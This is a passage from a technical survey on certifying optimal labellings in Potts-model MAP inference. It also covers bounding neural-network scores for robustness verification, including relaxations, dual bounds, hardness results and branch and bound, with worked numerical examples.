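### Expansion stability

Every labelling that the rounding can produce is either $g$ or an expansion of it, since all the nodes that change take the same label. The proof therefore only requires $g$ to have lower energy than its expansions. In *Beyond Perturbation Stability*, Lang and colleagues define an instance as $(2,1)$-expansion stable if its unique MAP labelling has lower energy than each of its expansions whenever every edge weight is between half its original value and its full value. The LP is tight on these instances too.

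This weaker condition, expansion stability, is much easier to check. The worst-case weights are the same as before, and once the MAP labelling is known, the check takes one minimum cut per label to find the best expansion.

An instance is $(1,2)$-stable if its MAP labelling survives any increase of the weights up to double. This isn't enough to guarantee that the LP finds that labelling, so it matters that the weights can also fall. Lang and colleagues give an example with three nodes joined pairwise, where the best labelling gives all three the same label, for an energy of 8. This labelling cuts no edge, so increasing the weights leaves its energy unchanged and can't lower the energy of any other labelling. The instance is therefore $(1,2)$-stable, but the LP reaches a lower energy of 7.5 by splitting each node between two labels.

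### Certified algorithms

A different approach is to find a problem that the algorithm's output solves exactly. In *Certified Algorithms*, Makarychev and Makarychev (2020) call an algorithm $\gamma$-certified if it always returns both a modified instance, in which each weight is between 1 and $\gamma$ times its original value, and an exactly optimal solution to that modified instance.

Such an algorithm is also a $\gamma$-approximation. Let $s$ be its solution and $s^*$ the true optimum of a minimisation problem. The modification lowers no weight, so the objective value of $s$ under the original weights is at most its value under the modified ones. Because $s$ is optimal under the modified weights, its modified value is at most that of $s^*$, which is at most $\gamma$ times the original value of $s^*$. If the instance is also stable to changes of up to $\gamma$, the modified instance has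 the same optimum as the original, so the algorithm returns the exact solution.

The converse fails, because a good approximation need not be optimal for any nearby instance. For minimum vertex cover (choosing the fewest nodes that touch every edge of a graph), a textbook method has an approximation factor of 2, but Makarychev and Makarychev show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is certified with a factor of $n^{1-\delta}$, for any fixed $\delta>0$. For multiway cut, their certified factor is slightly above $2-2/k$, while the best approximation factor is about 1.3.

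In *Graph cuts always find a global optimum for Potts models*, Lang and colleagues prove that the expansion move method is 2-certified for Potts models. If no expansion improves a labelling $\hat y$, then $\hat y$ is a global optimum once we double the weights of the edges it leaves uncut and keep the node costs unchanged. The LP is also tight on this modified instance.

The proof of the first part resembles Boykov and colleagues' argument for the factor 2. Take any rival $y$. For each label $\alpha$, let $\hat y^\alpha$ be the expansion that switches $\hat y$ to $\alpha$ on the region where $y$ has $\alpha$. Let $E_2$ be the energy with the uncut edges of $\hat y$ doubled. Then

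$$\sum_\alpha\big[E(\hat y^\alpha)-E(\hat y)\big]\;\le\;E_2(y)-E_2(\hat y).$$

Each node lies in one region, so the changes in node costs on the left add up to the difference in node costs between $y$ and $\hat y$. An edge that only $y$ cuts lies on the boundaries of two regions, so its weight appears twice on the left and is doubled on the right. An edge that only $\hat y$ cuts lies inside one region, and the expansion for that region removes its cost. Other edges can only lower the left side. If no expansion improves $\hat y$, the left side is at least zero, so the right side is too, and $y$ costs at least as much as $\hat y$ under the doubled weights.

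This result implies Boykov and colleagues' bound but is stronger. Lang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two nodes joined by an edge of weight 1. The first node can take label 0, which adds nothing to the energy, or label 1, which adds a small $\epsilon$. The second can take label 3, which adds nothing, or label 2, which adds $\epsilon$. The best labelling, 0–3, has energy 1. The labelling 1–2 has energy $1+2\epsilon$, so the factor-of-2 bound allows it even though both its labels are wrong. Since 1–2 cuts the only edge, doubling the weights of uncut edges leaves the instance unchanged. The labelling 1–2 is not optimal for that instance, so the theorem rules it out as a result of expansion moves.

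### A test with one minimum cut per label

The doubling theorem proves a labelling optimal for the wrong instance, one with heavier edges than the verifier was given. A short derivation corrects this by applying the theorem to an instance with lighter edges, so that the doubling leads back to the original. Given a labelling $\hat y$, the test has three steps:

1. Halve the weight of every edge that $\hat y$ leaves uncut.
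2. For each label, use a minimum cut to find the best expansion of $\hat y$ under these weights.
3. If no expansion has lower energy than $\hat y$, certify that $\hat y$ is optimal for the original weights.

We can run the test without knowing in advance whether $\hat y$ is the MAP labelling, because passing the test proves that it is. If every expansion is strictly worse, the inequality above also shows that $\hat y$ is the only MAP labelling. This strict form of the test is the same as checking expansion stability.

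The verifier doesn't have to trust the program that computes the minimum cuts. A flow with the same value as a cut proves that no cut has a lower value, and checking a flow takes only additions and comparisons. For a million pixels and 256 labels, the test needs 256 minimum cuts on graphs with about a million nodes, instead of a solution to the far larger local LP.

In another example of the test from Lang and colleagues, four nodes $u$, $v$, $w$ and $x$ form a row, joined by edges with weights 4, 3 and 3. Each of the three labels has cost 0 at every node, except that label 1 has cost 2 at $u$ and 100 at $x$, label 2 has cost 100 at $w$, and label 3 has cost 100 at $v$.

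The best labelling is 2, 2, 3, 3, with energy 3. Depending on where they start, expansion moves can stop at 1, 1, 1, 2, with energy 5. The test halves the weights of that labelling's uncut edges to 2 and 1.5. Switching $u$ and $v$ to label 2 then gives an energy of 4.5, so the labelling fails. The best labelling passes because every expansion move raises its energy to at least 3.5 under its own halved weights. So the test can certify the best labelling here, but expansion moves may not find it. The LP finds it because the graph is a tree.

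The test is sound but incomplete. A labelling can pass only if the LP is tight, so the test never certifies a labelling that the LP couldn't. Every labelling, even an optimal one, fails on the triangle from the section on relaxations, where the LP gives 1.5 and the least energy is 2. A failure therefore doesn't prove that a better labelling exists, because the expansion that lowers the energy under the halved weights may not lower it under the original ones.

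### From edge weights to score ranges

When a network computes the node costs, claim (b) needs a range for each cost instead of each edge weight. Suppose that $c(u,i)$ can take any value between a lower limit $\ell(u,i)$ and an upper limit $h(u,i)$, which are supplied by the methods for bounding a network's outputs described in the next section. The test for these ranges is again a derivation, and it uses the same idea as the worst-case edge weights.

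The energy difference between a rival $y$ and the labelling $\hat y$ depends on the node costs only where the two labellings differ. At such a node, the difference is smallest when the cost of $\hat y$'s label is as high as possible and the cost of $y$'s label is as low as possible. Define the worst-case costs as

$$c^*(u,i)=\begin{cases}h(u,i)&\text{if } i=\hat y_u,\\ \ell(u,i)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

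The scores $c^*$ minimise the difference for every rival at the same time. So if $\hat y$ is a best labelling under $c^*$, it is a best labelling for all scores in the range. The converse also holds, since $c^*$ lies in the range. Claim (b) for the whole range is therefore equivalent to claim (a) for $c^*$, so any method that proves claim (a) can be used: a tight LP, a dual bound equal to the energy of $\hat y$, or the cut test.

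The equivalence assumes that each score can take any value in its range, whatever the other scores are. A network's scores usually change together, so a labelling can fail the test even though the system's output never changes.

The same scheme handles uncertain edge weights. The verifier gives the edges that $\hat y$ cuts their highest weights and the uncut edges their lowest, then proves claim (a) for the resulting instance. If it uses the cut test for this proof, it halves the weights of the uncut edges once more.

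Lang and colleagues use a special case of these ranges. They call an instance $(2,1,\psi)$-expansion stable if it stays $(2,1)$-expansion stable when any node costs rise by up to $\psi$, and they show that the worst case is raising only the costs of the labels in the MAP labelling. If every node cost can instead move by up to $d$ in either direction, the worst case is that the MAP label's cost rises by $d$ at each node and the other labels' costs fall by $d$. Adding $d$ to all the costs at a node doesn't change the ranking of the labellings, so this is equivalent to raising the MAP label's cost by $2d$. A $(2,1,\psi)$-expansion stable instance therefore keeps its MAP labelling when every node cost is off by as much as $\psi/2$.

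### Three nodes with uncertain scores

An example in *Beyond Perturbation Stability* separates perturbation stability from expansion stability and shows how loose the cut test can be. Three nodes $u$, $v$ and $w$ are joined pairwise by edges of weight 1.1. The paper uses $1+\varepsilon$, with any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/3. Node $u$ must have label 1, at a cost of 0.5. Node $v$ may have label 1 at a cost of 1 or label 2 at no cost, and $w$ may have label 1 at a cost of 1 or label 3 at no cost. The labelling to verify gives all three nodes label 1.

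| Labels of $u$, $v$, $w$ | Energy | Energy with halved weights | Most that the gap can shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | – |
| 1, 2, 1 | 3.7 | 2.6 | $2d$ |
| 1, 1, 3 | 3.7 | 2.6 | $2d$ |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3.8 | 2.15 | $4d$ |

With halved weights, the labelling 1, 2, 3 has lower energy than 1, 1, 1, so the instance isn't $(2,1)$-stable. But 1, 2, 3 introduces two new labels at once, so it isn't an expansion of 1, 1, 1. The other two competing labellings are expansions, and both have energy 2.6, so 1, 1, 1 passes the cut test with a margin of 0.1.

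If every finite score can vary by up to $d$ in either direction, the gap to a rival that differs at one node can shrink by $2d$, and the gap to 1, 2, 3 can shrink by $4d$. In the cut test, the margin of 0.1 disappears at $d=0.05$. With the real weights, the gap to 1, 2, 1 is 1.2 and disappears at $d=0.6$, while the gap to 1, 2, 3 is 1.3 and disappears at $d=0.325$. The labelling therefore remains the best for all $d$ up to 0.325, but the cut test certifies less than a sixth of that range.

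The local LP certifies all of it. Let $a$ be the weight that the LP puts on label 2 at $v$, and $b$ the weight on label 3 at $w$. Under the worst-case scores, the LP's cost exceeds that of 1, 1, 1 by

$$(0.1-2d)(a+b)+1.1\max(a,b).$$

If $d$ is at most 0.05, no term is negative. If $d$ is larger, the expression is lowest for a given maximum at $a=b$, where it equals $(1.3-4d)\,a$, which is negative only if $d$ is above 0.325. Up to that value, no fractional solution beats 1, 1, 1, and above it the LP returns 1, 2, 3, which is a genuine counterexample.

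Expansion moves can also produce counterexamples if the verifier runs them under the worst-case scores without halving any weights, because any improvement they find is then real. In this example, a single expansion improves the labelling only when $d$ is above 0.6. With minimum cuts alone, the verifier can therefore prove that the claim holds for $d$ up to 0.05 and fails above 0.6, but must answer "unknown" in between. It is sensible to try the cuts first and solve the LP, or its dual, only if the cuts are inconclusive.

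### From an energy gap to a number of wrong labels

The previous section's row of 100 pixels had two labellings with almost the same energy that differed everywhere. Stability to changes in the scores rules this out. Suppose that $\bar y$ stays a best labelling when the cost of its label rises by $\psi$ at every node. Its own energy then rises by $\psi$ times the number of nodes, while a rival's rises only by $\psi$ times the number of nodes where the two agree. Since $\bar y$ is still at least as good, the original energies must satisfy

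$$\text{number of nodes where } y \text{ and } \bar y \text{ differ}\;\le\;\frac{E(y)-E(\bar y)}{\psi}.$$

Lang and colleagues call this a curvature result, because the energy must rise steadily with distance from the MAP labelling. They prove it for $(2,1,\psi)$-expansion stable instances, and it covers fractional LP solutions as well as labellings. For a fractional solution, the left side sums the weight that each node puts on wrong labels. The short argument above also works for fractional solutions, because the LP stays tight on these instances after the costs rise.

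In the row of 100 pixels, the all-kerb labelling differs from the best one at every pixel but has only 1 more unit of energy, so $\psi$ can be at most 0.01. In the three-node example, the true tolerance of 0.325 corresponds to $\psi=0.65$. The labelling 1, 2, 3 has 1.3 more energy than the best one, so the bound allows two wrong labels, which is the correct number. The cut test can certify only $\psi=0.1$, which raises the bound to 13 wrong labels, more than the number of nodes. A weak stability certificate can make the bound useless even when the labelling is quite robust.

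Lang and colleagues applied the theorem to three stereo problems, with images of 120 × 150, 125 × 150 and 383 × 434 pixels and five or seven depth labels. They compared the LP solution with the exact MAP labelling. None of the three problems was itself expansion stable. This also follows from the results, because the two labellings differed slightly on all three problems, and they would be equal on an expansion stable instance.

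Lang and colleagues therefore computed the bounds from a nearby stable instance. For each problem, they searched for the smallest total change to the node costs and edge weights that would make it $(2,1,\psi)$-expansion stable with $\psi=1$ while keeping the same MAP labelling. This search is a linear program, because linear constraints can express the condition that no expansion improves the labelling. They then measured the energy gap between the LP solution and the MAP labelling in the modified instance and divided it by $\psi$ to get the bound. The bound also applies to the original problem, because it compares the same two labellings.

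| Problem | Bound on the share of wrong labels | Actual share | Weights changed | Costs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsukuba | 0.0518 | 0.0027 | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Venus | 0.0214 | 0.0016 | 1.3% | 22.5% |
| Cones | 0.0437 | 0.0022 | 2.1% | 1.2% |

On Tsukuba, which has 18,000 pixels, the theorem limits the LP's error to about 930 wrong labels, while the actual number is about 50. The bounds on these images are 13 to 20 times the actual errors, but they are far better than a factor-of-2 guarantee could give. They are more useful for explaining why the LP does well on these images than for verification, because calculating them requires the exact MAP labelling, and anyone who has that can count the LP's errors directly.

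The bounds also depend on the LP solution's energy in the modified instance. A version that uses only the two instances is much weaker. With $\psi=4$, the best of the ten values that Lang and colleagues tried, this version allows errors at 49% of the nodes on Tsukuba and 28% on Cones.

They also studied random errors in the scores of a stable instance. If only the node costs have errors, and these are independent with typical size $\sigma$, then with high probability the LP solution mislabels at most about a fraction $1.7\,k\sigma/\psi$ of the nodes. For five labels, this bound falls below 100% only when $\sigma$ is less than about $\psi/8$. The worst-case result is already strong at that noise level, since it allows an error of $\psi/2$ in every score. If the 90,000 scores of an 18,000-pixel image with five labels had Gaussian errors of typical size $\psi/8.3$, only about three errors would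 exceed $\psi/2$.

### Stable parts and bad starting points

One ambiguous pixel is enough to break a stability condition on a whole image. Lang and colleagues noted in *Beyond Perturbation Stability* that nobody had yet shown a real problem to be $(2,1)$-stable. The cut test is therefore likely to fail for the complete labelling of most images, even when only a few pixels are in doubt.

*Block Stability for MAP Inference* requires a weaker condition. Lang and colleagues prove that the LP solution has the correct labels on any block of nodes that is stable in a suitable sense, even if the rest of the graph isn't, and they found large stable blocks in real vision problems. In their later paper they called this condition unsatisfactory because it depends on quantities from the LP's dual and so doesn't explain when or why such blocks arise. This limits the condition as an explanation, but a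 verifier that has already solved the dual has those quantities.

Expansion moves have a similar guarantee for parts of a graph. Lang and colleagues consider a set of nodes $S$ such that, for all edge weights between their original and doubled values, every labelling that differs from the MAP labelling on $S$ has higher energy than the MAP labelling. The expansion method always finds the MAP labels on $S$, wherever it starts. By the doubling theorem, the method's result is optimal for one of these sets of weights, so it must match the MAP labelling on $S$.

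Outside such a set, expansion moves can return different labellings for the same scores, depending on the starting labelling and the order of the labels. Lang and colleagues bounded how far any of these results can be from the MAP labelling. By the doubling theorem, each result is optimal for its own doubled weights, so they searched for the labelling with this property that differs from the MAP labelling at the most nodes. This search is an integer program too large for standard solvers, so they relaxed it to a linear program, which can overestimate the worst case but not underestimate it. For comparison, they computed a second bound using only Boykov and colleagues' limit on the energy.

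| Problem | Bound from the doubling theorem | Bound from the energy limit | Worst result found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsukuba (stereo) | 29.0% | 82.1% | – |
| Venus (stereo) | 37.5% | 70.3% | – |
| Plastic (stereo) | 37.3% | 77.9% | – |
| Road (segmentation) | 17.1% | 25.6% | 11.4% |
| Bikes (segmentation) | 14.6% | 22.9% | 8.2% |
| Car (segmentation) | 8.1% | 22.5% | 7.4% |

The percentages are shares of wrongly labelled nodes. Lang and colleagues looked for bad results by starting the expansion method from a rounded version of the worst case the linear program had found. On the car image, this gave a labelling with 7.4% wrong labels, so the bound of 8.1% is nearly as low as it could be. This labelling also shows that the image isn't stable to doubled weights, since expansion moves would otherwise always find the MAP labelling.

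The bounds are lower for the segmentation problems, whose costs come from training, than for the stereo problems, whose costs the designers set by hand. Lang and colleagues do not settle whether training tends to produce stable problems. They suggest encouraging stability directly by adding a term to the training objective that penalises a model when small changes to its edge weights alter the best labelling.

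## Bounding a network's scores over a set of inputs

The tests in the previous section need a lower and an upper limit for every score. When a neural network computes the scores from an image, each limit has to hold for every image in the allowed set. Because this set is infinite, running the network on samples can disprove a limit but can't prove one. The methods that prove limits rely on relaxations, as the methods for labelling do.

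Most of this research concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron is active when $z$ is positive.

Take a very small network for one pixel. Let $g$ be the cost of kerb minus the cost of road, so that road is the cheaper label as long as $g$ is positive. Two brightness values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, can each vary between −1 and 1, and the network computes

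$$a_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad a_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad g=2.5-a_1-a_2.$$

If both neurons are active, their outputs add up to $2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is active, its output is at most 2. So the true minimum of $g$ is 0.5, and road has the lower cost for every allowed image. The methods below differ in how close they come to proving this.

### Intervals, triangles and linear bounds

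Interval arithmetic computes a range for every neuron, working forward through the network. To find the smallest value of a weighted sum, it takes the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight, as Tang sets out in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022). In the example, both sums lie between −2 and 2, so both outputs lie between 0 and 2, and $g$ is at least $2.5-2-2=-1.5$. This bound is poor because the outputs cannot both equal 2 for the same input, since $a_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2=1$ and $a_2$ only when $x_2=-1$. But the method takes little computation, because one forward pass bounds all the scores.

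The triangle relaxation keeps more of the connection between a neuron's output and its sum. Suppose $z$ can lie anywhere between $l<0$ and $u>0$. The points $(z,a)$ that the neuron can produce form a bent line, and the relaxation allows every point in the triangle around it:

$$a\ge 0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

A neuron that is always active or always inactive over its range needs no relaxation. All the constraints are linear, so a linear program can find the lowest output they allow.

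Linear bound propagation gets a bound from the same lines by substitution, without a solver. In the example it takes four steps:

1. Find a range for each neuron's sum. Here both are $[-2,2]$.
2. Choose one upper and one lower line for each neuron. The upper line is $a\le (z+2)/2$, and the lower line can be $a\ge\alpha z$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
3. Work backwards from the output. Both neurons lower $g$, so replace each with its upper line. This gives $g\ge 0.5-(z_1+z_2)/2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two sums.
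4. Write the sums in terms of the inputs. The $x_2$ terms cancel, which leaves $g\ge 0.5-x_1$, and the lowest value of this over the allowed inputs is −0.5.

Where a neuron raises the output, step 3 uses its lower line instead. In a deeper network, the method repeats steps 3 and 4 for each layer until only the inputs remain. It must also run the whole procedure for the neurons in the hidden layers, because step 1 uses their ranges. Structured outputs require many runs. A segmentation network that scores 20 labels for each of a million pixels has 20 million scores. Each score needs a lower and an upper limit, so the method runs 40 million backward substitutions for the scores alone.

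The bound of −0.5 is better than −1.5 but still doesn't prove that road is cheaper. The linear program over the triangles also gives −0.5, so the looseness here comes from the relaxation, not the shortcut.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) fits many published methods into this scheme. Fast-Lin and DeepZ give the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the lower slope separately and get better results. Later versions of CROWN improve the bound further. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient ascent, while β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN add constraints explained in the sections below.

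### Any slope and any price gives a sound bound

A second example shows what carries over from labelling and what doesn't. Two neurons, $a$ and $b$, both compute $\max(0,x)$ for an input $x$ between −1 and 1. The network outputs $a-b$, which is always 0.

To bound the output from below, linear bound propagation uses $a\ge\alpha x$ and $b\le (x+1)/2$, which gives

$$a-b\;\ge\;\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\right)x-\tfrac12.$$

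With $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$ the bound is −1, and with $\alpha=1/2$ it is −0.5. Every slope gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for a good one and stop at any time. A message-passing solver can likewise stop with any shift $\phi$ of the costs.

The dual methods make the resemblance exact. Lagrangian decomposition gives each neuron its own copy of the input, $x_a$ and $x_b$, and drops the requirement that the copies be equal. Instead it charges a price $\lambda$ for any difference between them and minimises the two parts separately:

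$$\min_{x_a}\big[\max(0,x_a)-\lambda x_a\big]+\min_{x_b}\big[\lambda x_b-\max(0,x_b)\big].$$

When the copies are equal, the $\lambda$ terms cancel, so for any $\lambda$ the sum of the minima is at most the true minimum. At $\lambda=0$ the minima are 0 and −1, which sum to −1. At $\lambda=1/2$ they are 0 and −1/2, which sum to −1/2, and no other $\lambda$ gives a larger sum. The terms $\lambda x_a$ and $\lambda x_b$ serve the same purpose as the messages in labelling.

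For labelling, the best dual bound equals the minimum of the local LP. Salman and colleagues attach a Lagrange multiplier to every equation in a network and prove that the best dual bound equals the minimum of a relaxation that treats each nonlinear function separately and as tightly as possible. For ReLU networks, this relaxation is the triangle relaxation. The theorem also covers sigmoid and tanh functions and max pooling over non-overlapping windows. Starting the dual from the exact nonconvex problem therefore gives no tighter bound than starting it from the relaxed one.

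Unlike in labelling, the bound is guaranteed to be sound only if the ranges $l$ and $u$ are valid, because the triangles depend on them. An error in the range of one hidden neuron can make the final bound false, whatever the values of the dual variables. A verifier that checks somebody else's bound therefore has to check every range it depends on.

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, estimate these ranges from random samples instead of proving them. The estimated ranges are narrower, and using them made the tolerated change to the input up to 3.62 times as large as with worst-case methods. The results hold with a confidence of at least 99%, so they are statistical guarantees, like those of randomised smoothing, and not sound bounds in the sense used so far.

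### Why no finite factor holds

The cancelling neurons also show that the triangle relaxation has no finite approximation factor. At $x=0$ the relaxation allows $a=0.5$ and $b=0$, so its maximum for the output is 0.5. The true maximum is 0, and multiplying 0 by a finite factor cannot give 0.5. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the relaxation's maximum to 500 but leaves the true maximum at 0, so no fixed additive error bound holds for all networks either.

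Rounding the local LP for a Potts model gives a solution within a factor of 2 of the optimum because every edge term is non-negative, and the proof can bound each one separately. In a network, the output weights can have either sign, so the true output may be a small difference between large terms. The relaxation makes a separate error in each term, and these errors don't cancel.

No method can remove the problem for all networks unless P = NP, because deciding whether some input in a given region leads to an output in a given region is NP-complete for networks with piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, credit the proof to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. A construction by Edoardo Manino, which Ladner and colleagues describe as a source of test problems for verifiers, shows that one hidden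 layer is enough to make the decision this hard. It starts from a 3-SAT problem, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all $m$ clauses in a list, where a clause is a condition such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$".

A small change to this construction also rules out approximation. Let each input $x_i$ range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For each clause, one neuron computes how far the clause is from being true. For the clause above, this is

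$$\max\big(0,\;1-x_1-(1-x_2)-x_3\big).$$

When every input is 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more neurons per input compute $b_i=x_i-\max(0,2x_i-1)$, the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The network's output $G$ is the sum of the clause neurons' outputs plus $m$ times the sum of the $b_i$.

$G$ is 0 at any assignment that satisfies the formula. If no assignment satisfies it, $G$ is at least 1 everywhere. Rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives a point where at least one clause is false, so the clause neurons add up to at least 1 there. Rounding $x_i$ moves it by $b_i$ and changes at most $m$ clause neurons by at most $b_i$ each, so at the original point the clause neurons add up to at least $1 - m\sum_i b_i$. The second part of $G$ adds $m\sum_i b_i$, which brings the total to at least 1.

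The output $G$ is never negative, so an approximation factor for its minimum is well defined. Any algorithm with a finite factor would have to return 0 exactly when the formula has a solution, and would therefore solve 3-SAT. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a finite factor, even for networks with one hidden layer and inputs in a box. Li and colleagues prove the same kind of result for labelling with unrestricted edge costs, but a factor of 2 is achievable when the edge costs are Potts costs. Networks trained in the usual way don't satisfy any comparable restriction.

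There are related theorems about other quantities. Weng and colleagues proved in 2018 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest harmful change to the input within a factor of $0.99\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons and a change is measured by summing the changes to all inputs. In 2024, Froese, Grillo and Skutella ruled out constant-factor approximation of a ReLU network's maximum output. In 2025, Froese, Grillo and colleagues extended this to any factor for networks with one hidden layer. They also showed that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, so under a standard assumption, the running time can't be a fixed polynomial in the network's size multiplied by a function of the number of inputs.

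These worst-case results don't show that a particular trained network is hard to verify, just as the worst-case difficulty of labelling is a poor guide to how hard it is to label a stereo image.

### Semidefinite relaxations and their factors

Semidefinite programs do have proven factors for some quadratic problems, and one of these problems arises in networks with a single hidden layer. Some verifiers first bound how fast a score can change and then multiply by the size of the allowed change. Let neuron $j$ have input weights $w_{jk}$ and output weight $v_j$. If the verifier ignores which combinations of active neurons can occur together, the fastest possible change is

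$$\max_{s,t}\;\sum_{j,k} v_j\,s_j\,w_{jk}\,t_k,$$

where each $s_j$ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, and each $t_k$ is 1 or −1. We can replace $s_j$ with $(1+\sigma_j)/2$, where $\sigma_j$ is 1 or −1, and the problem then contains only products of two signs. The relaxation replaces the signs with vectors of length 1, as in the relaxation of Max-Cut. Grothendieck's inequality, a classical theorem, shows that the relaxed maximum is less than 1.783 times the true one.

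The factor applies to this simplified problem, not to the score itself. For the cancelling neurons, the simplified problem allows $a$ to be active while $b$ is inactive, which gives a rate of change of 1 when the true rate is 0.

A more direct approach is to write the ReLU as the quadratic condition $a(a-z)=0$ together with $a\ge0$ and $a\ge z$, and then relax these conditions. Salman and colleagues place this method outside their framework, so their theorem doesn't limit it. Tang reports another researcher's proof that the relaxation is tight for a single layer, and an argument that it is probably not tight for several.

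The relaxation can't be tight for every single-layer network, however. The 3-SAT construction has one hidden layer, and we can solve semidefinite programs to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time, so tightness would imply P = NP. The cancelling neurons give a direct counterexample. The relaxation replaces the constant 1, the input and the two outputs with vectors, and each product with an inner product. The vectors $(1,0)$ for the constant, $(0,1)$ for $x$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for $a$ and $(0,0)$ for $b$ satisfy all the relaxed conditions and give $a-b$ the value 0.5, as the triangles do.

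Adding two conditions fixes this example. In the real network, the products $a(b-x)$ and $b(a-x)$ are never negative, because their factors are never negative. Combined with the quadratic conditions, the relaxed versions of these two conditions give $\langle a,b\rangle\ge\langle a,a\rangle$ and $\langle a,b\rangle\ge\langle b,b\rangle$. The squared distance between the vectors $a$ and $b$ is then at most zero, so they are equal. The added conditions work because each involves both neurons.

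### How much the triangle relaxation loses in practice

Before 2019 it was unclear how much of the error in fast methods came from their shortcuts and how much from the triangle relaxation itself. Salman and colleagues separated the two by solving the relaxation exactly, which also requires solving linear programs for the ranges of hidden neurons. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years and covered ReLU networks of several sizes for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), some trained normally and some trained for robustness.

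For each image, the experiments measured the largest change per pixel that provably leaves the predicted class the same. The exact relaxation gave only slightly larger values than a fast dual method by Wong and Kolter. A search for changes that alter the predicted class, which gives an upper limit on the true value, found none until the change was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the relaxation could certify.

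Some of that remaining gap may come from the search, which can miss harmful changes. But Salman and colleagues also measured the share of images that an attacker could cause a network to misclassify, using integer programming to get exact answers for some networks. The exact relaxation didn't close much of the gap there either. They concluded that faster solvers for the same relaxation would not make verification tight, and called this limit a convex relaxation barrier.

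Training affects how much the barrier matters. Salman and colleagues note that exact integer programming is fast on networks trained with Wong and Kolter's relaxation and much slower on normally trained ones. Similarly, Meshi and colleagues found that training with the local LP tends to make that LP tight.

### Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

The barrier applies to relaxations that describe a neuron only by its sum $z$ and its output. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still relax one neuron at a time but keep its separate inputs. In the road-and-kerb network, this adds the constraints

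$$a_1\le 1+x_2,\qquad a_2\le 1-x_2.$$

Both are valid because $x_1$ is at most 1 and the right-hand sides are never negative. Together they give $a_1+a_2\le2$, so $g$ is at least 0.5, which is the exact minimum. The triangles don't give this bound because at $x_1=x_2=1$ the second sum is 0, and a triangle that depends only on the sum still allows $a_2=1$. The new constraint forces $a_2$ to be 0 there.

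Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive all such inequalities for a neuron whose inputs lie in a box, and prove that together they give the tightest possible convex relaxation of that neuron. At a given point, the gap between the two relaxations' upper limits can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. A neuron with 10 inputs can have as many as 1,260 of these inequalities, but an algorithm can find the most violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs, so a solver adds only those it needs.

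Two verifiers use this result. One solves linear programs, and the other uses fast substitution. The fast one verified more than any method limited to triangle relaxations could, even one that solved them exactly. Both were also competitive with slower methods that relax several neurons together.

Keeping the inputs separate leaves the bound for the cancelling neurons at 0.5, because each neuron has only one input and the triangle is already its tightest relaxation.

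### Constraints on several neurons and cutting planes

For the cancelling neurons, the missing constraint is $a\le b$, which involves both of them. Finding such constraints for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz compute them only for a small set of neurons and use ordinary lines for the rest. They choose the set with rules that other verifiers use to select which neuron to split into cases, because these rules pick out neurons where the ordinary relaxation is loose.

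Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested it on fully connected networks for handwritten digits. It solved 49% more problems than the basic version and took 17% less time. They prove that the new ranges are never wider than those from single neurons. The test networks are a narrow sample, so the gain may differ for convolutional networks, the usual choice for labelling pixels.

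A verifier can also add constraints one at a time as cutting planes, which are inequalities that every real computation of the network satisfies but the current relaxed solution violates. They have the same purpose as the cluster tables that close the gap on the labelling triangle. GCP-CROWN builds cutting planes into linear bound propagation, and a later method, BICCOS, derives them from the results of branch and bound.

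No efficient method of this kind can be exact for every network unless P = NP. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that finding the tightest convex relaxation of a whole network is at least as hard as verifying the network.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases instead of tightening a single relaxation. It picks a neuron whose sum can have either sign and considers the active and inactive cases separately. In each case, the neuron is linear and needs no triangle. For the road-and-kerb network, linear bound propagation gives these bounds on $g$:

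| Case | Lower bound on $g$ |
|---|---|
| No split | −0.5 |
| First neuron inactive | 0.5 |
| First neuron active, second not split | −0.5 |
| First neuron active, second inactive | 0.5 |
| Both neurons active | 0.5 |

The bound without a split is reached at $x_1=1$, but the real network gives $g=0.5$ there, so the violation is a false alarm and the verifier has to split. After the first split, one case is verified and the other has the same bound as before. Splitting that second case verifies it too. The three resulting cases cover all inputs, so $g$ is at least 0.5, which completes the proof.

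A split also restricts the inputs, since the active case contains only inputs for which the neuron's sum is positive. β-CROWN adds this restriction to the bound with a multiplier $\beta\ge0$. As with $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, every allowed value of $\beta$ gives a sound bound.

If the verifier splits every undecided neuron, the network is linear in each case and a linear program gives the exact answer. Branch and bound is therefore complete, but with $N$ undecided neurons it may have to examine $2^N$ cases. A good relaxation reduces this number by settling many cases before every neuron is split.

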